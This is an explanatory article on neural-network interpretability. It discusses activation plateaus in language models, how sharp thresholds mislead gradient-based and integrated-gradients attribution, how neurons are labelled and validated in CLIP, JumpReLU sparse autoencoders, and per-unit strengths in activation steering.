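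One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". Along the path between them, the final state of the small model Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, then changed quickly, then barely changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of mist and a cloud of dust, the change was nearly linear.

Janiak and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The curves were nearly straight in untrained models, and the jump became steeper with training and model size. The researchers measured the steepest slope of each curve separately, so the trend doesn't just come from averaging curves whose jumps line up. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. However, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B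 using rotations, so the exception may depend on the method or the Gemma version.

Changing t moves every channel of the residual stream at once, which changes the input to every later neuron. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had different signs at the two ends of the path, although the output appeared to cross only one boundary. The curve doesn't link the jump to any particular gate.

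Two further runs could test a particular neuron. In one, the researcher would keep the first prompt's state and move only that neuron, in small steps, from its value at A to its value at B. A jump during this run would be evidence of a threshold in the neuron's output response. In the other, the researcher would repeat the full path with the neuron frozen. If the jump still occurs, the neuron isn't necessary for it.

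### MLPs or attention?

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, froze whole blocks in GPT-2 Large by replacing each block's output with its average over the path. The plateaus remained almost intact when they froze the attention blocks, but disappeared when they froze the MLPs. A version of the model without layer normalisation had nearly the same plateaus as the original, so normalisation, like attention, doesn't seem to be essential.

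The plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper with every layer between the change and the measurement. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the MLPs were most sensitive to their inputs near the boundary, and that these sensitivities roughly multiply from layer to layer. A steep jump can therefore build up even if no single layer changes abruptly. Suppose each layer stretches distances by 10% near the boundary and shrinks them by 10% elsewhere. After 30 layers, distances near the boundary have grown by a factor of (1.1/0.9)³⁰, or about 410, relative to distances elsewhere.

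Attention could also produce plateaus. It uses the softmax function to turn the tokens' scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If only two tokens compete and the difference between their scores goes from −4 to 4, one token's weight rises from 2% to 98%, with most of the change in the middle. In an online discussion of *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, one reader asked whether the regions came from attention acting like a Hopfield network, a model of memory that pulls its state towards stored patterns. Another proposed that the MLPs cause this pull instead, and that it removes noise added by attention.

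The freezing experiment points to the MLPs, but it comes from one model and a few example prompts. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, OLMo and Qwen models in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, and also attributed the effect mainly to the MLPs. In some of their tests, they isolated the MLPs by removing all the earlier text except a marker at the start. This left attention with almost nothing to choose between, so those tests are weak evidence about its role. One of their main measurements had a similar shape with the text left in, so it is less likely that removing the text created the effect.

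### Why a model might have plateaus

One proposed reason for these abrupt changes is error correction. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have channels, so active concepts slightly disturb the others. Later layers would work better if they ignored small disturbances but still responded to real changes in a concept.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a consequence of this idea. If later layers watch for particular concepts, pushing the state towards one concept should have more effect than an equally large push split between two. They obtained a gender direction, for example, from the average difference between prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". Let x and y be the push in two directions, each as a fraction of the push needed to leave the plateau in that direction alone. They fitted the edge of the plateau with

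xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture leaves the plateau at the same total push as either direction alone. If each direction had its own independent threshold, p would be infinite and the mixture would need a push 41% larger. In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for concept directions, which means a push about 6% larger, and 2.03 for random directions. Values of p for concept directions were also above 2 in five other models.

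The model seems to treat these directions differently, but the measured values are much closer to what we would expect with no thresholds than with independent ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's own. They also defined the edge of the plateau as the point where the response reaches half the maximum response of whichever direction has the smaller maximum. The exponent therefore describes the shape of the edge, and a gradual response could give the same value as an abrupt one. They add that plateaus could come from a general robustness learned in training, or from layers that pull unusual states back towards ordinary ones.

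Finlayson and colleagues favour a version of the last idea, in which each real state sits in a basin that pulls in nearby states. They found barriers, where small differences grow, between pairs of real states but generally not between pairs of artificial states with similar statistics. Llama's next token also tended to change from English to Chinese as they pushed its state from one basin to another. On new web text, the best fixed push strength left 8.2% of tokens non-Chinese. Choosing the strength of each push so that the state ended in the Chinese basin lowered this to 6.6%. This modest improvement suggests that the basins matter for the output, but each push still changes many channels at once.

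All of these experiments used language models. Shinkle and Heimersheim cite work showing that trained classifiers stretch the space around class boundaries, so image models may have plateaus too. But those plateaus would still be a property of whole layers.

### An answer that flips

Some jumps come only from how a researcher records the output. Suppose an image classifier has to choose between "fox" and "dog", and raising one neuron's activation a changes the gap between their logits in a straight line:

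logit of dog − logit of fox = 2(a − 3)

The classifier turns the logits into probabilities with the same softmax function that attention uses. For two answers, the probability of "dog" is

P(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(a − 3)))

| Activation | Logit gap | Probability of "dog" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | fox |
| 1 | −4 | 0.02 | fox |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 | fox |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
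| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | dog |
| 5 | 4 | 0.98 | dog |
| 6 | 6 | 0.998 | dog |

All three columns describe the same sweep. The gap rises by 2 for every unit of activation, with no change in rate at 3. The probability rises mostly between 2 and 4, and the top answer changes all at once.

The flip is equally abrupt for a neuron with almost no effect. If the gap were 0.01(a − 3), the probability would hardly change, but the answer would still flip at 3. The position of the flip also depends on the rest of the photograph. If something else in it adds 2 to the original gap, the flip moves from 3 to 2.

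The probability curve is less misleading than the label, because its width depends on how strong the neuron is. With a slope of 2 logits per unit of activation and a standard deviation of 2, the width is 1.1, which isn't sharp. For the width to fall below 0.25, the neuron would have to change the gap by almost 18 logits per standard deviation of its activation. Few neurons are likely to be that strong, but a researcher who sweeps a group of neurons together could easily reach such a slope.

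With three answers, logits that change linearly with the activation can produce a band, a middle range of activations where one answer is on top. If the logits at activation a are 4 for "cat", a + 1 for "fox" and 2a − 4 for "dog", the top answer is "cat" up to an activation of 3, "fox" from 3 to 5, and "dog" above 5. The probability of "fox" rises and then falls, although its logit only rises.

To check for this kind of jump, a researcher can plot the gap between the logits of the two competing answers next to the probability, using the same runs. A single logit can mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If the gap plots as a straight line, the jump comes from the softmax or from picking the top answer, but if the gap also jumps, the change happened inside the network. Janiak and colleagues checked this for their dissimilar prompts and found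 that the logit gap followed much the same curve as the final state, so the softmax doesn't explain their plateaus.

The probability is still worth plotting because it shows whether a change in the gap matters for the answer, but it can hide a real threshold. If the gap jumps from 8 to 12 at some activation, the probability rises only from 0.9997 to 0.99999, which looks flat on an ordinary plot.

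## What thresholds mean for explaining neurons

Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Sweeping each neuron's activation in 50 steps would take about 12 million model runs per prompt. Researchers therefore usually estimate a neuron's effect from a slope and then describe the neuron in a few words, but a threshold can make both the estimate and the description inaccurate.

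### When a slope misleads

Suppose a neuron with activation a adds this amount to an image classifier's score for "dog":

y = 2 · max(0, a − 4)

The neuron has no effect on y until its activation passes 4, and each further unit of activation adds 2 to y. Gradient attribution multiplies the slope of y at the neuron's current activation by the planned change in activation.

| Change in activation | Slope at the start | Predicted effect | True effect |
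|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| From 5 to 0 | 2 | −10 | −2 |

In the first row, the neuron seems to have no influence, because the slope at 1 doesn't reflect what happens above 4. In the second row, its influence seems five times as large as it is, because the method extends the slope at 5 down to 0, although the line is flat below 4.

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with the average slope along the path. For a neuron that moves from a₀ to a₁, the estimate is

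(a₁ − a₀) · ∫₀¹ y′(a₀ + t(a₁ − a₀)) dt

where y′ is the slope and t goes from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end. On the way from 1 to 6, the slope is 0 for three units and 2 for the other two, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8 × 5 = 4. On the way from 5 to 0, the slope is 2 for one unit out of five. The average is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.4 × (−5) = −2. Both are correct, because the slope is the rate at which y changes, and adding up that rate over the whole path gives the total change.

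Researchers more often apply the method to a model's inputs. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) gives that standard version and lists sensitivity among its guarantees, meaning that an input that affects the output gets a nonzero score. The plain slope at a = 1 does not satisfy sensitivity.

In practice, the method estimates the integral by averaging the slopes at a limited number of points, often ten, and a narrow threshold can fall between two of them. In the earlier example, the "dog" score is flat up to an activation of 6, rises by 2.4 between 6 and 6.4, and is flat again. With ten points at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, every slope is zero, so the estimate is zero. Shifting the points so that one lands on 6.2 gives an estimate of 6, two and a half times the true effect. The method is therefore least reliable for the sharpest thresholds,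 unless it uses many more points.

A simpler way to measure a single neuron's effect is to set its activation to the new value and run the model once more. This gives the exact effect with less computation than ten slopes. The advantage of slopes is that one backward pass, a calculation that starts at the output and works back through the network, gives the slope for every neuron at once. Integrated gradients keeps this advantage only if all the neurons change together. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a popular version that does this, averaging the slopes while the whole input changes gradually from one prompt to another. A neuron's score then depends on how the other neurons change, so it can differ from the effect of changing that neuron alone.

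Averaging the slopes also removes the evidence for a threshold. The slopes at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2, which puts the bend between 3.5 and 4.5. A straight line with a slope of 0.8 would give the same average, so the separate slopes are worth keeping if they have already been calculated for a neuron.

### Estimates compared with true effects

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked slope-based estimates against real interventions in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They replaced a component's activation with its value on a slightly different prompt and measured the change in the output, then estimated the same change from slopes. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

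| Model and task | Single slope | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing the right name | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-2, choosing a larger number | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Integrated gradients had a smaller error than the single slope in all nine tests where Zhang and Wang ran both, but the error was often still large. That is odd, because an exact integral along the path of the intervention would leave no error. Something besides too few steps must contribute, at least for Pythia-410M on the name task, where the reported error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.8% with about 40.

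Using a separate path for each component also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang put the figure at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more, counting only attention heads, which there are far fewer of than neurons.

They propose a cheaper correction that adds the curvature at the starting point:

effect ≈ slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

Here δ is the change in activation. The correction lowered the error by 56 to 67% when Zhang and Wang intervened on neurons' pre-activations, but by only 2 to 7% when they intervened on activations. They attribute the small gain to responses being nearly linear after the activation function is applied, which fits the straight lines that *Neuron Empirical Gradient* found for random neurons. But a small gain could also occur if the response bends too far from the starting point for a local measurement to detect. In the worked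 example, the correction would change neither of the wrong predictions, because the curvature is zero at both a = 1 and a = 5.

Their warning score can miss the same kind of error. It divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the slope estimate, so a high score means the estimate is probably unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. For the example neuron at 5, the score is zero, although the estimate is five times too large.

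Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error comes from the part of the network after the component. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). One can therefore infer very little about the shape of a neuron's output response from whether it uses GELU or ReLU.

Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that many components' errors have the same sign on a given prompt. They measured 256 neurons per layer exactly, used part of that sample to find the typical error, and shifted the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by that amount. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error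 by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly.

The choice of sample affects which thresholds a researcher finds. A neuron with an activation of 1 and a threshold at 4 has an estimate of zero, so a researcher who checks only the largest estimates will miss it. Zhang and colleagues draw part of their sample equally from small, medium and large estimates, so such neurons may be included. But the shared correction won't fix the estimate for a rare neuron of this kind that the sample misses.

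An attribution also applies only to the intervention it estimates. *FlyHack* (2026) tested slope-based scores in a model of a fly's visual system, where the effect of changing each connection could be measured separately. Scores calculated for setting a connection to zero agreed well with the true effects (0.90 on a measure of agreement). They agreed poorly with the effects of a different replacement value (0.19), but recalculating them for that value raised the agreement to 0.88. Similarly, the true effect of the example neuron at 5 is 2 if the replacement is 0, and 1 if the replacement is 4.5.

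### Ten neurons that look equally good

Researchers evaluate a neuron's label as well as its effect. The usual evidence for a label is selectivity, or how well the neuron's activation separates pictures of a concept from other pictures. In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) asked whether selectivity is enough evidence for a label. The thesis covers ten neurons in the last convolutional block of CLIP, including the Trump neuron that Goh and colleagues described.

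Bocini's selectivity score is roughly the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random control picture. His causal score measures how far CLIP's final vector for an image moves when he changes the neuron. The robustness score compares activations on clean images with those on noisy, shuffled or adversarially altered copies that people can still recognise. For the human score, 110 participants typed what they saw in images that strongly activate the neuron, and Bocini counted how often they named the concept. Seven of the ten neurons appear below.

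| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal effect | Robustness | Human recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Sailboat | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Mushrooms | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Trump | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Fashion model | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Puppies | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The other scores can distinguish these neurons, but selectivity can't, partly because Bocini chose them for being selective. He cites the Arabic neuron as having perfect selectivity and "zero causality", but its causal score of 0.21 is slightly above the average for the ten. He also reports that the average of the first three scores predicts human recognition better than selectivity does, but the correlation is 0.33 across ten neurons (p = 0.35), so this could easily be chance.

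The human score is based partly on synthetic images that Bocini optimised to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. Participants recognised Trump in about 65% of the altered photographs but in none of the synthetic images, which activated the neuron most strongly. "Trump" is therefore a good label for the activations that photographs produce but a poor one for higher activations.

The causal score can't reveal a threshold, because Bocini multiplied each neuron's activation by only two factors, 0 and 2, and averaged the sizes of the two effects. In the earlier example of a neuron with y = 2 · max(0, a − 4) and a normal activation of 5, setting the activation to 0 lowers y by 2 and doubling it raises y by 10, so the average effect is 6. A neuron with no threshold that adds 1.2 to y per unit of activation would change y by 6 in each direction, which gives the same average. Reporting the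 two effects separately would at least have shown whether the response was lopsided.

For the sailboat neuron, Bocini also plotted factors of 10 and 100 on a few images. The relative change in CLIP's vector was about 0.1 at a factor of 2, 1.5 to 1.9 at 10, and 36 to 45 at 100. These factors are too far apart to locate a bend, and the two larger ones push the neuron far beyond its usual range.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) also used factors of 0 and 2 in *MICLIP*. They argue that a larger activation doesn't necessarily mean that a unit matters more. For each ImageNet class, they picked five units in a transformer version of CLIP and measured how accuracy changed. When they picked the units by activation alone, removing them lowered accuracy by 23.3 points and doubling them lowered it by 8.1. Accuracy therefore isn't linear in the factor and must peak somewhere between 0 and 2. This doesn't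 show a threshold in any one unit, because the five units changed together and accuracy depends on which answer scores highest.

### Units with a learned cut-off

Some researchers conclude that neurons are the wrong units to label, and that a network's real features are directions that involve many neurons. Sparse autoencoders try to find these features by rebuilding a layer's activations from a larger set of learned units, most of which are off for any given input. One type applies a function called JumpReLU to each unit's pre-activation z:

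JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Training sets the cut-off θ separately for each unit. If θ is 3, a pre-activation of 2.9 gives 0 and one of 3.1 gives 3.1. An ordinary ReLU unit that stays off up to 3 would output only 0.1 for 3.1. JumpReLU can therefore zero out weak signals without shrinking strong ones. The design dates from 2024 and is still in use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* inserts JumpReLU autoencoders after each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using versions with about 100 units active at a time.

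Unlike ReLU, this function jumps at its cut-off, θ, and its slope doesn't capture the jump. If θ is 3 and z goes from 0 to 5, the unit's activation also goes from 0 to 5. The slope is 0 up to the cut-off and 1 after it, so integrated gradients gives an estimate of 2, however many steps it uses. The missing 3 is the height of the jump. For the same reason, the autoencoder can't learn θ from ordinary slopes, and training has to use an approximation, since a tiny shift in θ changes nothing for almost every input.

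The cut-off is part of the autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping few units on. A θ of 3 is evidence that this cut-off suits that task, but it doesn't show that the original network treats 2.9 and 3.1 differently.

### Does the threshold belong to the neuron?

A neuron's threshold can move from one photograph to the next when other neurons feed the same later neuron, and learned features offer a steadier way to describe it. Suppose a later ReLU neuron has the pre-activation

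0.5a + 0.5b − 3

where a and b are the activations of two earlier neurons. It switches on when a + b passes 6. A researcher who sweeps the first neuron will find its threshold at 6 on photographs where b is 0, at 4 where b is 2, and at 2 where b is 4. Measured along the sum a + b, the threshold is always at 6, so the sum is the better unit for describing it.

Overlap can also create a boundary in the recorded activations, as the weighted sum did for the neuron that responds weakly to dogs and strongly to snow. Raising that neuron's activation by hand while the network processes a photograph of a dog doesn't activate the other neurons that respond to snow. If overlap is the whole explanation, an activation sweep should therefore show no matching boundary.

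Both arguments are hypothetical, but they can be tested. To test the argument about the moving threshold, one would vary the neuron's activation on many photographs and plot the results first against that activation, then against the activation of a learned feature that includes the neuron. If the curves line up only in the second plot, the threshold belongs to the feature.

Shi and colleagues provide some evidence for learned features as units for controlling vision models. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they chose five units per class with their own method and then doubled or removed those units.

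| Model | Neurons doubled / removed | Autoencoder units doubled / removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +5.3 / −17.2 | +3.9 / −11.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | +0.2 / −0.04 | +5.6 / −32.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | +1.1 / −1.5 | +5.9 / −17.7 |

The learned units did far better than the neurons in both transformers, but somewhat worse in the convolutional network. However, Shi and colleagues count any single dimension of a layer's output as a neuron. In the two transformers, these dimensions are channels of the residual stream, and no activation function acts on them individually. The transformer results therefore show that learned units are better than channels, but not how they compare with the neurons inside the MLPs.

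In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets the model choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". To test a set, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured how much of the logit gap between the two verb forms remained. Then they replaced only the units in the set to see whether the gap disappeared.

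Sets of MLP neurons could be about 100 times smaller than sets of channels from the MLPs' output. With integrated gradients, autoencoder units still needed somewhat smaller sets than neurons did. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, and about 200 neurons then preserved almost the whole effect. RelP freezes the nonlinear steps at their current values, so it needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. It can rank neurons well without estimating each effect correctly. For the example neuron at 5, it would still predict a drop of 10, because freezing the ReLU in its "on" state continues the slope of 2 below the bend.

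Arora and colleagues also argue that autoencoders have drawbacks of their own. Autoencoders never reconstruct the activations perfectly, so some of the model's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. They can also split a single concept across several units.

Their second example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Hand-picking neurons makes the explanation look tidier than the full set would, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

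They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group by itself, multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 on 50 questions of this kind. They recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. That is good evidence that a single neuron can affect the answer, but it isn't evidence of a threshold, because they recorded probabilities instead of logits.

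A small set of neurons can therefore be enough to explain a behaviour, at least for simple language tasks. None of them has to have a threshold or respond linearly. A particular threshold may still be easier to describe along a learned feature.

### What a label should contain

A one-word label such as "dog" leaves out the activation range, which is why La Rosa and colleagues label five ranges separately, NeuronLens gives each concept its own range, and Oikarinen and Weng list a weight for each concept. It also leaves out whether the neuron raises or lowers the model's output score. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to divide ResNet-50's top logit among the channels of a hidden layer for 50,000 ImageNet pictures. ReLU keeps activations from being negative, but a channel's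 contribution can still be negative, so a highly active channel may lower the score. In early layers, channels that pushed the score up strongly in some parts of the image tended to push it down strongly in others. This link weakened in later layers, so a label that gives a single direction is more likely to be accurate there.

In gated language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron can respond to different things in each case. Arora and colleagues add a plus or minus to each neuron's name to show which sign a description refers to. The neuron they swept has a minus in its name, so its description, about the word "is" in connection with state capitals, applies to its negative activations.

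*LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to remove the object named in a ResNet-50 neuron's label, such as a barometer, while keeping the rest of the scene. If the activation falls, that is better evidence for the label than a collection of barometer photographs that activate the neuron, because other things in those photographs might explain the response. But *LINE* compares only two versions of each scene, so it can't show whether the activation would fall gradually or suddenly as the barometer faded out.

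For the dog neuron from the beginning, in the version with a straight-line output response, a usable label might read:

> Among 100,000 ordinary photographs, those that activate the neuron just below 5 mostly show foxes, cats and rugs, while those that activate it above 5 mostly show dogs. On the one photograph used to measure the neuron's effect, each unit of activation from 0 to 10 raised the "dog" logit by 0.3. No tests covered drawings or activations above 10.

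This description is longer than "dog", but it shows that the boundary at 5 is in the photographs and that the neuron's effect does not jump there.

A label of this kind also helps with steering, where researchers often change many neurons by the same amount or the same factor. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 2, and their effects begin at 4 and at 8. Adding 4 to each brings both to 6, which is above the first neuron's threshold but below the second's. Multiplying can also fail, because a neuron at 0 stays at 0 whatever the factor, and doubling a negative activation makes it more negative.

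In the French translation task, *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* found that the best strength varied substantially between units, even after the researchers scaled each change to the unit's usual difference between prompts with and without examples of the task. Some of the 16 units with the highest predicted benefit lowered the correct answer's logit. Testing each unit at several strengths before steering would identify these units and give a sensible strength for the others. Testing 64 units at ten strengths takes 640 runs per prompt. The best strengths may still shift when all the units change together.
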